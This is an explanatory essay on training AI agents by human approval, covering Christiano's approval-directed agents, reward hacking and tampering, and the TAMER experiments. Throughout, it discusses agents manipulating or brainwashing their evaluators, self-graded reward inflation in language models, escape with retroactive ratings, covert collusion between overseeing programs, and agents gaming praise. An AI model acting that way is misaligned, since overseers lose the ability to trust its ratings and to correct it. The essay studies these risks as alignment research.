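# Training AI agents to maximise human approval: manipulation of evaluators and competition with planners

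## Approval, reward and planning: the terms of the question

In approval-based training, an evaluator rates each of an artificial agent's actions, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. The evaluator can be a person, a group, or a model trained to predict a person's rating. The usual alternative scores an agent on the eventual results of its actions. Paul Christiano proposed the approval version in 2014, under the name "approval-directed agents", and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned a version of it into a formal training method. The approach is attractive for safety because, if distant outcomes do not affect training, the agent gains nothing from manoeuvres that would only benefit it later, including manoeuvres against the people who rate it. The worry is that the agent also misses what it could have learned from those outcomes.

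Suppose a software assistant handles correspondence for a small firm and has to email a client whose contract runs out soon. It can send a friendly note, a discount offer or a blunt reminder, and nobody will know for about four weeks whether the client renews. The assistant is the agent. Everything outside it, including the client, the inbox and the manager, is its environment, and the situation at a given moment is the state. The assistant's policy is the rule by which it picks an email in each state. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error: the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent makes high-reward choices more often.

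### Rewards that arrive late

The field's standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the agent's goal as the total reward over the long run, and writes that total as the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each step is a working day and a renewal earns a reward of 10, which arrives as Rₜ₊₂₁, about four weeks after Monday's email. The renewal adds about 8.2 to the return of that email if γ = 0.99, about 3.6 if γ = 0.95, and nothing if γ = 0.

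In that last setting, the myopic one, the sum shrinks to its first term, Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁, and training adjusts each action by the reward that directly follows it. The optimisation horizon, meaning the number of steps whose rewards count, is one. Sutton and Barto warn that taking immediate reward can prevent an agent from getting larger rewards later. If the assistant earned a point for every same-day reply it received, myopic training would teach it to send whatever gets a quick reply, even if the reply is a cancellation.

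The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. It depends on what the agent does next, so the most useful version, q\*(s, a), assumes that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Anyone who knew q\* could choose an email without planning, by sending the one with the highest q\*.

The assistant isn't given that table, so ordinary reinforcement learning estimates it from experience. The assistant sends thousands of emails, some clients renew and others leave, and the algorithm attributes those results to the earlier emails. An agent that has learned this way to act for distant consequences is a planner, and so is one that explicitly searches through possible futures before acting.

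### Putting the foresight in the rating

An outcome reward is a score for what happened, such as 10 if a client renewed. Approval is a score that an evaluator gives an action after considering its probable consequences. For example, a manager reads a blunt reminder to the client, thinks that this client hates pressure and will leave, and rates the reminder 2 out of 10. The manager gives this rating within a minute, based on a prediction of the next four weeks.

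Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give an exact definition. Approval feedback is a function δ(s, a) that is higher for whichever action the human prefers in state s, with long-term consequences taken into account. It need not estimate the total future reward. It only has to put the actions in the right order. Since the consequences are already inside the rating, they recommend training on it with γ = 0. The two objectives then look like this, with E standing for the average over everything that might happen:

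Ordinary: choose a to maximise E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …]

Myopic, on approval: choose a to maximise δ(s, a)

If the evaluator's favourite action in every state is also the one with the highest q\*, both lines pick the same action, so myopic training need not produce short-sighted behaviour. The assistant can pass up a quick reply today for a contract next month, provided the manager would do the same. Uesato and colleagues assume an evaluator who knows the environment well enough for this to hold, and their experiments used a synthetic approval signal that satisfied the assumption. A real manager won't satisfy it completely, and a good part of the argument over approval is about how much that matters.

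Using approval as a reward also goes against textbook advice. Sutton and Barto say that reward should specify what the designer wants done and leave the method to the agent. A chess program, for example, should get reward only for winning, because a program that earns reward for taking pieces might take pieces and lose the game. In practice, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reward functions often mix people's actual goals with their beliefs about how to reach them.

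Over a long horizon, that mixture is dangerous. An assistant that added up its future ratings could raise its total by upsetting clients and then calming them, since calming an angry client earns high marks. With a one-step horizon, this particular trick no longer works, because the email that upset the client gets no credit for the marks earned later. The designer then wants the signal to reflect the manager's beliefs about good methods, including the mistaken ones.

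### High scores without the work

Farquhar and colleagues describe reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* gives a well-known example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could score highly without finishing the race. Usage varies slightly between papers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, and treats them as a type of specification gaming, which covers any case where an agent satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose.

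For approval, the number of steps in a hack matters a great deal. A single-step hack is one bad action that gets a high rating, such as a chatbot's reply that flatters the user's mistaken belief. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Our assistant might first persuade the manager to grade it by the number of replies it gets, and then send emails that clients cannot avoid answering. Persuading the manager earns no reward in itself, and the annoying emails would have scored badly under the old grading. Under myopic training, the reward for the emails no longer reinforces persuading the manager. Myopic training does not prevent flattery, as Farquhar and colleagues concede.

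Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, excluding behaviour that only games the reward. The boat agent gamed its score but did not interfere with how it was scored. The assistant would be tampering if it edited the program that totals its ratings, or if it hid a client's complaint so that the manager rated the assistant on false information.

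The process that produces feedback includes the evaluator's mind, which an agent can also influence. Uesato and colleagues imagine a personal assistant, trained on its user's reported satisfaction, that gradually makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy or gets the user into the habit of giving high ratings.

Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the agent takes over its reward signal and neglects the task. The word goes back to experiments of 1954 in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode, and did so compulsively. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential survey from 2016, <br>

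already used the word for machine-learning systems. That survey describes the mismatch behind such failures: the learning system is a potentially powerful agent, while the reward function is a static object with no way of responding to attempts to game it. The textbook picture avoids the problem by definition, since Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, beyond its power to change at will. An assistant that writes to its own manager does not fit that picture.

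A short horizon also doesn't prevent tampering when the reward for it is immediate. Africa and Ting (2025) prove this for a simple setting in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Rewards run from 0 to 1. Honest work earns an average of at most r per step, where r is below 1, and a tampering action that earns 1 is always available. With discount factor γ, tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), while working honestly for one step and then acting optimally is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least 1 − r whatever the value of γ, so it is better for myopic and far-sighted agents alike.

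They then trained two small language models that graded their own answers. When the self-grade was the reward, the reward of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose to about 0.95 on a news-summary task, while its measured accuracy was near 0.05. With an outside grade as the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Each update used only the reward from the round just finished, so the training was close to myopic, but this did not prevent the inflation. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, because the models also overrated their summaries when the self-grade did not affect the reward, though by less (about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when it did). An agent that sets its own grade is the easiest case for tampering, and most evaluators are harder to control.

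### Incentive, motive and behaviour

Saying that an approval-trained agent "wants approval" conflates three different things. The first is the training incentive, meaning which behaviour the procedure strengthens, and researchers can often work this out on paper. The second is the learned motivation, meaning whatever goals or habits the finished network has. The third is the agent's behaviour, which an experimenter can observe, at least in the situations they think to test.

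Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the reward used to train an agent is a poor guide to what the agent is motivated to pursue. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the binning, which may have involved rubbish and bins but no thought of the button. Selecting for high reward doesn't show that the robot is motivated by reward either. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red things as strongly as for seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other things.

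Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards and learn no separate model of the world. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* thinks that this restriction concedes most of the argument. In the contributor's view, capable agents will predict the results of their actions and choose on that basis, as people do for important decisions, and will pursue reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Turner argues from the mechanics of training and from analogies with people, and does not rule out agents that value reward.

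An agent trained on approval may not behave as its incentives suggest. It may have an incentive to tamper but never do so, because, as Uesato and colleagues note, tampering also takes capability. Removing the incentive does not guarantee good conduct either. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method only stops reinforcement learning from encouraging multi-step hacks, and that a model with a "character" from some other part of its training might pursue them anyway. A short-range training target can also produce longer-range structure. Language models write coherent paragraphs, for example, although their basic training only rewards predicting the next fragment of text. Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to the training objective and do not cover the learned model's goals. Proofs about incentives therefore need to be supplemented with tests of behaviour, though good behaviour in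 a test is weak evidence about motive.

### The two questions

Do agents trained on approval avoid manipulating their evaluators, and can they perform as well as planners? The second question, about competitiveness, matters because developers are unlikely to adopt a safer method that produces much weaker agents at the same cost.

Rating an assistant's actions before their results are known limits the reward for deception, but it can also leave the assistant less effective than a planner. If a manager waits four weeks and rates an email by whether the client renewed, she is rewarding the outcome, and whatever secured the renewal gets the credit, including an invented deadline she never noticed. If she rates the draft before it is sent, the invented deadline earns credit only if it fools her. But suppose emails sent at seven on Thursday mornings do twice as well, for reasons nobody understands.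 A planner can discover this from the results, while the approval-trained assistant gets no credit for choosing that time until the manager believes it helps.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a general trade-off. Assuming perfect optimisation, the more a rating depends on the outcome the agent achieves, the higher the measured reward and the lower the safety. When ratings depend less on real results, the agent has fewer opportunities for manipulation, but it can also learn less beyond what its evaluator knows. A better-informed evaluator can reduce this loss. The manager could study the firm's old correspondence, or hire somebody to do it, before she rates anything. But she cannot wait to see what Monday's email did without weakening the protection against manipulation. Even if she doesn't wait, an assistant with a short horizon still has a reason to write emails that merely look promising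 to her.

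## Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents

A manager who marks a draft email within a minute puts only a minute's thought into the mark. In December 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, proposed that an agent should instead go by the mark she would give after thinking about the email for a long time. His essay, which a website of explanatory articles reproduces in full as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, calls the agent Arthur and the evaluator Hugh. For every available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate:

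choose a to maximise E[Hugh's rating of a after long consideration]

The average E is taken over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say. Hugh usually doesn't rate anything, so Arthur has to predict the rating he would give. Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed behaviour, in which an agent picks actions for the outcomes they lead to. If Arthur were in charge of a firm's correspondence, a goal-directed version would look for the email that will produce the most renewals, while an approval-directed version would look for the one that Hugh, given a few hours, would call the best to send.

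How to program this depends on the AI available. In the easy case, the system can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, the programmer asks it how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. At the other extreme, the system handles only exact mathematical statements, so someone must define Hugh's reflection formally. Christiano had sketched such definitions but was hesitant about them. He was also uneasy about a third case, where Arthur has to learn what approval means from examples. This case is the closest of the three to how developers train AI systems today.

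### Learning approval from examples

Here Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of the observation at each time step T and of a function approval[T](a), which gives a rating for every possible action at that step. Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval[T](a), then records the next observation. Hugh can at any time rate any action for any step, including actions Arthur never took. Arthur then updates the model and chooses again.

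Christiano claims that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate" Hugh's judgments, even though a clever Arthur will work out that approval[T](a) stands for whatever number Hugh eventually types in, which seems like a reason to interfere with the typing. He contrasts Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses actions to maximise its predicted reward. AIXI would manipulate Hugh if that increased its predicted reward.

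A reader doubted this because Arthur looked like AIXI with a horizon of one step. The reader thought that if Arthur found an argument that scrambled Hugh's values and made him give the highest rating, Arthur would surely use it. Christiano replied that an action can affect its rating both by being what Hugh rates and by changing how Hugh rates things. One-step AIXI counts both effects, while Arthur counts only the first.

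In his example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 above X. If Hugh would normally rate X 0.5 and Y 0.6, he would rate them 0.7 and 0.8 after X. One-step AIXI compares the ratings it would receive, 0.7 for X and 0.6 for Y, and takes X. Arthur compares both actions under the same version of Hugh, who rates Y higher whether or not X has raised his ratings, so Arthur takes Y.

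The argument is less secure when manipulation reverses the order of Hugh's ratings. With some invented numbers:

| | Do nothing | Hack Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from Hugh as he is | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rating from Hugh once hacked | 0 | 1 |

One-step AIXI compares 0.9 for doing nothing with 1 for hacking, so it hacks. Arthur has to guess which Hugh will enter the ratings, which depends on what Arthur is about to do. Let p be the probability that Arthur gives to its own hacking. Doing nothing then has an expected approval of 0.9(1 − p), and hacking has 0.1(1 − p) + p. If p is 0.1, doing nothing wins by 0.81 to 0.19. If p is 0.6, hacking wins by 0.64 to 0.36. Hacking has the higher expected approval only when p is above about 0.44, so Arthur's prediction of its own behaviour can be self-fulfilling.

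The 2014 essay mentions this dependence on self-prediction only in a parenthesis. In the later discussion, Christiano said it was hard to know what would happen in such a case. He also described a worse case, in which Arthur predicts that a future Arthur will escape and enter retroactive ratings that favour escape, and makes the prediction true by acting on it.

So the original claim was too strong. Arthur has no built-in incentive to corrupt Hugh, but it can acquire one from its own expectations. Christiano put more weight on two other protections. The designer can make each action too small to contain a whole takeover, and can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Under that definition, a hacked Hugh's rating doesn't count. But a hacked Hugh can't be trusted to report the rating he would otherwise have given, so in practice Hugh needs to rate the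 action before Arthur takes it. Christiano agreed that learning from examples was much weaker than his other versions, and he wouldn't have wanted to use it where the stakes were high.

### The bridge

Hugh should still give the higher rating to the action with the better expected consequences. Christiano suggests that in simple settings Hugh can rate the best action 1 and all others 0. This goes wrong when Hugh knows more than Arthur.

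Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge or take a detour. Arthur puts the chance of a collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Under the 1-or-0 rule, crossing earns 1 if the bridge holds, and the detour earns 1 if it collapses. The expected ratings are 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so Arthur drives across. The rule makes Arthur maximise the chance of being right, regardless of how bad it would be to be wrong.

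One remedy is for Hugh to judge the decision by what Arthur knew, giving a bad rating for crossing a bridge that Arthur didn't know to be safe, even if it holds. The other is for Hugh to rate the outcomes on a scale. If a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse 0 and the detour 0.995 because it wastes a little time, then crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour.

Hugh's ratings have to be precise, however. If he rates the detour 0.95, Arthur still crosses the bridge, because any detour rating below 0.99 loses on this scale, and few people rate things that precisely. Precision matters less if the scale allows large negative ratings for disasters. If a collapse is rated −100, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and almost any rating for the detour is higher.

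Christiano recommends using both remedies, and says they are easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering. He also wants Hugh to insist, when the stakes are high, that Arthur sometimes consult him in person even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when it only believes it knows.

### As good as the weaker of the two

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so Christiano concludes that the lesser of their abilities limits Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur plays moves that Hugh would consider good, rather than the actually good moves an ideal agent would play. Arthur won't play a sacrifice if Hugh can't see the point of it after long study.

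Christiano argues that having Hugh rate Arthur's actions has advantages over having Hugh do the work himself. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs without spending his actual time on it. The hypothetical Hugh can think for longer than would be practical in reality, with powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight. He can also rate very small decisions. In chess, he might rate each choice of which line of play to examine next, rather than the program's final move. A program that makes billions of choices with that much thought behind each could be far cleverer than Hugh. Arthur can also help make Hugh a better evaluator for a stronger successor, an idea that Christiano later developed into a research programme called iterated amplification.

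Most of these answers rely on a Hugh who exists only in Arthur's predictions. No training set can include what Hugh would say after a century with a thousand assistants. If Arthur has to learn from real ratings, a real person has to do the thinking, as Christiano acknowledges in *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up on Arbital from about a year later. Reflection then means something like a week of a person's time with whatever AI assistants exist, and he calls it a big open question whether that would leave the person well enough informed to judge the AI's decisions.

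The follow-up also gives a reason why a modest evaluator could be enough. Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh doesn't need to find out where the diamond actually is. He only needs to judge which box is the better bet for someone with the AI's information and the AI's time to think. Evaluating one action takes only the knowledge of the agent that proposes it, whereas evaluating a whole future might take more wisdom than anyone has.

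Hugh may still need to know a lot. If the email assistant had discovered the advantage of Thursday mornings, Hugh would have to get that fact from the assistant and believe it before he could rate the timing properly.

### Lock-in, failure and growth

A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, since agents generally try to preserve their goals. Arthur has no such tendency and will repair its own reasoning, or replace Hugh with a wiser evaluator, if Hugh would approve. The abstract follow-up extends this to Arthur's theories of probability and rational choice. Designers need not settle these in advance, because Hugh would give a low rating to any repugnant action that a bad theory led to. He would also give Arthur a low rating for ignoring an order to switch off, even if Arthur thought it could serve him better by staying on.

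A manipulator could also exploit this flexibility. One reader pointed out that persuading Hugh once to hand over his role is much easier than influencing every rating he gives. Christiano regards it as a feature that the evaluator can change while the evaluator's values stay the same, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they will.

Christiano also expected approval-direction to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and evaluated actions only superficially, he says, Arthur would be lackadaisical rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and people would soon notice. This is plausible if Hugh's errors are vague or random. But a superficial rater also gives high marks to whatever looks good at a glance. Christiano says elsewhere in the essay that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval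 might find and take those actions. How gently Arthur fails therefore depends on how hard it searches for actions that Hugh would rate highly.

Christiano hoped that, in the long run, people could start with simple agents and simple evaluators and improve them together. He saw his proposal as a practical form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", which means defining what is good by describing how to find out. The early evaluators would have to recognise real improvements and approve of more powerful evaluators. Christiano expected that they would, but in 2014 he had no proof or experiment to show it.

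### Approval all the way in

Predicting what Hugh would rate highly is difficult, and Arthur might pursue this as a goal, running a calculation because it will help with the prediction. Arthur would then appear approval-directed but be goal-directed internally. To address this, Christiano proposes internal approval-direction, in which Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly.

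The abstract follow-up defines V(a) as how good Hugh would consider action a on reflection. A designer can have the program choose every internal step for its effect on V(a), the rating of the final action. The designer can also give each internal decision i its own function, Vᵢ, to rank the steps available at that point. Christiano prefers separate functions where feasible.

The choice matters when Hugh makes mistakes. Suppose a quirk of psychology leads anyone who reads a certain sentence to give it full marks. A program built around V(a) has a reason to look for that sentence. With the separate functions, the program would first have to start searching for quirks in Hugh's psychology, which Hugh would disapprove of. Christiano's own example is a search for unknown software flaws that would let the agent register maximum approval.

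Approval can't govern every step. A computer has to move numbers between a processor's registers even to decide whether Hugh would approve of moving a number between registers, so checking every step would never end. Christiano replied that goal-directed programs have the same limit. At the lowest level, both kinds of program run instructions and rules of thumb that somebody picked because they tend to serve the overall purpose. A reader suspected that each level would pass Hugh's errors down to the next. Christiano answered that problems arise only if there is a goal-directed level beneath the lowest approval-directed one.

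For a neural network, this condition is hard to check, let alone meet. Developers usually train networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the weights, working backwards from a score for the final output. Christiano says that this can be seen as a crude way of deriving each Vᵢ from V, and that if it is too crude, the designer may in effect end up with the program built around V(a). He didn't think this would be a disaster, because the system would still give bad actions low scores, but it would lose the protection against exploiting Hugh's errors. There is also much more data about cause and effect than about what people approve of.

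### Descriptions that corrupt the judge

A reader of the 2014 essay imagined a computer that could simulate Hugh exactly. For each course of action, a fresh copy of Hugh reads a description and turns a dial to show his approval. The reader argued that, with a wide enough search, Arthur will find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. A reply said this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences. If he rates single actions, the search can find only single actions that win him over. The reply added that the damage comes from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from carrying it out.

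Rating one action at a time helps more when the actions are small. The description of a single keystroke leaves little room for brainwashing, but an entire email or a page of program code leaves plenty. The harm also extends beyond the description, because Arthur will then carry out an action that no uncorrupted Hugh has judged. The abstract follow-up lists this problem among its concerns. If people's ratings train the system, training will favour actions that distort a person's judgement merely by being viewed, and Christiano notes that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

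Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, objected to the optimism of Christiano's later essay on Arbital, *Act based agents*. Christiano argues that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He describes a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations of human preferences around the correct one. An agent that lands anywhere in it, he argues, will ask its user what to do without manipulating the answer, and this will lead to the right place in the long run.

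Christiano reports Yudkowsky's objection that a program that predicts humans might generalise badly. It might predict that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much someone values an outcome. Its version of utility would differ slightly from what people really value. In some unusual situation, that difference could lead it to kill its users, or do something else irreversible, because it predicted they would approve.

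Christiano was "not impressed". He wrote that a human would find this prediction comically bad, so the question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice. People often say which actions they would regard as catastrophic mistakes, and a program only has to connect those statements with what they approve of. Expected-utility theory also predicts real human decisions so poorly that a learner would have little reason to adopt it. Arthur does not have to get a strange case right the first time, as long as it notices that its hypotheses disagree and asks.

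This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's example. A comment by Ryan Carey on the same Arbital page is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on the predictor making absurd predictions. Carey wrote that if Arthur picked from the things people ordinarily do, actions close to good ones might well be good. But Arthur optimises, and optimisation can find extreme actions that nobody foresaw. A simple statistical example shows part of the problem. Suppose that a thousand actions all deserve a rating of 0.5, and that the predictor makes independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the thousand predictions will be about 0.82 on average. Arthur would choose that action because of the error, and the expected error would grow with the number of actions compared.

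In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they had different expectations of how much learning could achieve. If a user says "paint all the cars pink", an approval-directed agent treats the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. It considers both whether a step helps to paint all the cars and whether it has huge side effects. Christiano wanted people to reject plans with huge side effects so that the agent would learn to avoid them. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to be easy to learn.

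### Christiano's doubts and a change of mind

Christiano ended the 2014 essay with three concerns. He wasn't sure that Arthur could be as useful as a goal-directed agent without an extremely powerful Hugh, or that examples alone could define approval, though he was cautiously optimistic about both. He thought the most important concern was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

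He had also argued that black-box search probably couldn't produce such agents. In this approach to building AI, developers test many candidate agents and keep those that behave well, without looking at how they work inside. He expected there to be too little data on approval to guide the search, which would probably produce agents that internally pursued the test score as a goal. Agents that maximised reported approval in the tests also might not do so elsewhere.

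He later withdrew this conclusion in an added note. He now felt that developers could probably make approval-directed agents by powerful black-box search or by gradient descent, and his priority was to handle that case or understand exactly what prevented it. He referred readers to work in progress and didn't answer the three arguments one by one. In a second note, he wrote that this kind of training most resembles learning from examples. Christiano thus came to rely on the version of his proposal that he had trusted least, and on the kind of training for which internal approval-direction is hardest to arrange.

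### A protocol with a challenger

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a system that Christiano said people could already write the code for. It has two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes an action, and the system nearly always carries it out without further checks. In a small, random share of cases, B reviews the proposal first. If B lets it pass, the system carries out the action and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator gives A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then discards the proposal and asks A for a new one. B therefore gains on average by challenging whenever it thinks the operator is more likely than not to agree with the challenge.

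The operator can start more approval-directed agents to help her find faults in the proposal, and B can check every action those agents take. Christiano regards the agents' help as critical.

The protocol never carries out the proposals that the operator scores, so A's score can't depend on what an action would do in the world, including any effect on the operator. A can still influence her through the text of the proposal and its accompanying explanation.

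The scheme therefore depends on good explanations. Christiano hopes that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, that the operator, with her assistants, can evaluate the explanations as if she were as clever as those systems, and that A won't learn to make proposals that are useless but immune to criticism. He admits that the first hope would be hard to achieve. It seems much easier to train a drone on how well it flies than to build one that can explain why a particular motor command is right.

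Christiano also separates attacks the system can recover from, such as a lie that B exposes, from those it can't, such as a threat to the operator or a break-in that registers approval before B can respond. An earlier draft used a less intelligent program to screen what A and B produced. He dropped the program after realising that A and B might covertly communicate with it, and remarked that this might be a bad omen.

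Christiano set a demanding standard for competitiveness. If people can automate a task at some cost, an approval-directed agent should be able to do it for not much more, and in a way that the operator is happy with. For example, if developers could train an AI to design a rocket because a rocket would help it make paperclips, they should also be able to train an approval-directed agent to design the rocket without the aim of making paperclips. He conceded that a system built straight away would fall short of the best performance in most fields.

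### Act-based agents

In *Act based agents*, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with agents that imitate what the user would tell them to do and agents that infer what the user would prefer them to do. These act-based agents all work from the user's short-term preferences about actions and have no long-term goal for the world. A chess player can have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning, or having a fulfilling life, and act-based agents work from preferences near the start of that list. Christiano admitted that he wasn't clear on the essential difference between such agents and ordinary rational ones. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about whether there is any difference, since an agent that maximises approval is still maximising something and might still try to trick its evaluator.

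Arthur is supposed to follow Hugh's short-term preferences on reflection rather than his immediate ones. An online comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, explains the difference with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network outputs immediately, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many continuations.

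According to Arbital, a fundamental drawback of all act-based agents is that they have only as much foresight as the user. Christiano thought that users could keep up if they had AI assistants of their own and could delegate to people they trusted. He thought it would be close enough if a user needed a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI makes in seconds. But a rival who trains on results avoids that delay, and Richard Ngo's 2020 criticisms returned to the burden such training places on the evaluator.

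Steven Byrnes never believed that iterated amplification (IDA) would work well, and in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) he tried to separate Christiano's idea from it. Byrnes builds on a distinction by Abram Demski. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function will edit the function, unless it uses the current function to evaluate the plan to edit it. Likewise, an agent that maximises a human's evaluation will deceive or brainwash the human, unless the present, unbrainwashed human evaluates that plan.

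Byrnes thinks human pride already works like this. Someone who takes pride in honesty, and admires a person who prizes it, would love that person's praise but dislike the idea of getting it by a trick. The imagined Hugh disapproves of the trick now, even though it might impress the real Hugh later. Byrnes says only that this disapproval counts against the trick, and that other motives may outweigh it. One commenter worried that if imagined approval drifts from what is actually good, nothing will correct it.

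Two problems that Demski raised remain. First, Hugh, the human evaluator, can't rate every plan the AI considers, because there might be billions or trillions of them in a form no person can read. A learned imitation of Hugh has to rate them instead, and it may disagree with him. Second, if the AI proposes an idea in physics that Hugh has never heard of, the imitation has no basis for rating it. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether either problem has a solution.

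## Learning to predict a person's judgement: TAMER and the 2017 preference experiments

An approval-directed agent needs a way to predict its evaluator's ratings, and researchers had built one six years before Christiano described Arthur and Hugh. *TAMER: Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes an agent that learns only from a person who watches it and signals praise or blame. The agent fits a model to these signals, uses it to predict the signal each available action would get, and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

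The agent's discount factor γ is 0, so it ignores all later signals. Knox and Stone justified this by assuming that the trainer already considers an action's long-term implications when she reacts to it. Uesato and colleagues later built the same assumption into their definition of approval feedback.

### Praise and blame in Tetris

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris, where a player stacks falling pieces and clears rows by filling them. The agent chose where each piece would land from the legal placements. It described each placement by how much that placement changed 22 features of the board, such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The predicted signal was a weighted sum of those changes.

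Suppose every weight starts at 0, the agent makes a hole, and the trainer signals −1. The model predicted 0, so its error is −1, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight on holes moves to −0.1. The model now predicts a signal of −0.2 for a placement that makes two holes, and the agent favours placements that make none. Silence doesn't count as a signal, since a trainer who is content may leave the agent to play.

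Nine people trained the agent, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The quickest self-taught program in Knox and Stone's comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. But some of the slower ones eventually cleared far more lines, and the best cleared about 586,000 per game after 3,000 games.

Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. This looks like the limit Christiano predicted, where the evaluator's ability caps the agent's. Knox and Stone instead suspected their learning method, perhaps because its step size was fixed or because a weighted sum of 22 features was too simple to capture a person's judgement. Their comparison can't show which explanation is right.

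It would have been hard for this agent to manipulate anyone. Its model contained column heights and holes, and nothing about the trainer.

### Which action was the praise for?

A Tetris program can wait for the trainer's reaction after each piece, but a robot that moves several times a second is already doing something else by the time the trainer presses the button. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) explains that later versions of TAMER therefore spread each signal over several recent actions, using weights based on an estimate of how long people take to react.

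Suppose a robot acts four times a second (the numbers here are invented). From the spread of human reaction times, its designer estimates that a button press refers to the latest action with probability 0.1, the one before it with probability 0.6, and the one before that with probability 0.3. The agent then counts a press of +1 as evidence about all three actions, with those weights. A single press doesn't show for certain which action the trainer meant, but if she presses the button every time the robot turns towards her, turning towards her will receive more of the credit than the various actions that happened to come just after it.

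### What goes wrong when praise adds up

TAMER's one-step horizon was an extreme case of a common practice, discounting future reward heavily. Knox and Stone noticed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that everyone who had trained agents on human signals had used unusually heavy discounting, often with γ between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a signal one second away counted for only about 13% of its value. Nobody had pointed out this pattern before, and Knox and Stone thought they could explain it.

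Human trainers mostly give praise. In the earlier TAMER experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative in total. This is harmless if the agent maximises only the next reward. But many tasks end when the agent reaches a goal, so an agent that maximises its total future reward can collect more by not reaching it.

Imagine a robot learning to leave a room. The trainer gives +1 for each of three moves towards the door. The robot then comes to a fork. Two more moves, each worth +1, take it through the door and end the episode. A wrong turn earns −1 and leads straight back to the start, where the robot can collect the three +1s again. At the fork, the two plans have these values:

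| Discount factor γ | Leave the room | Turn back and keep circling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 49.2 |
| 1 | 2 | no upper limit |

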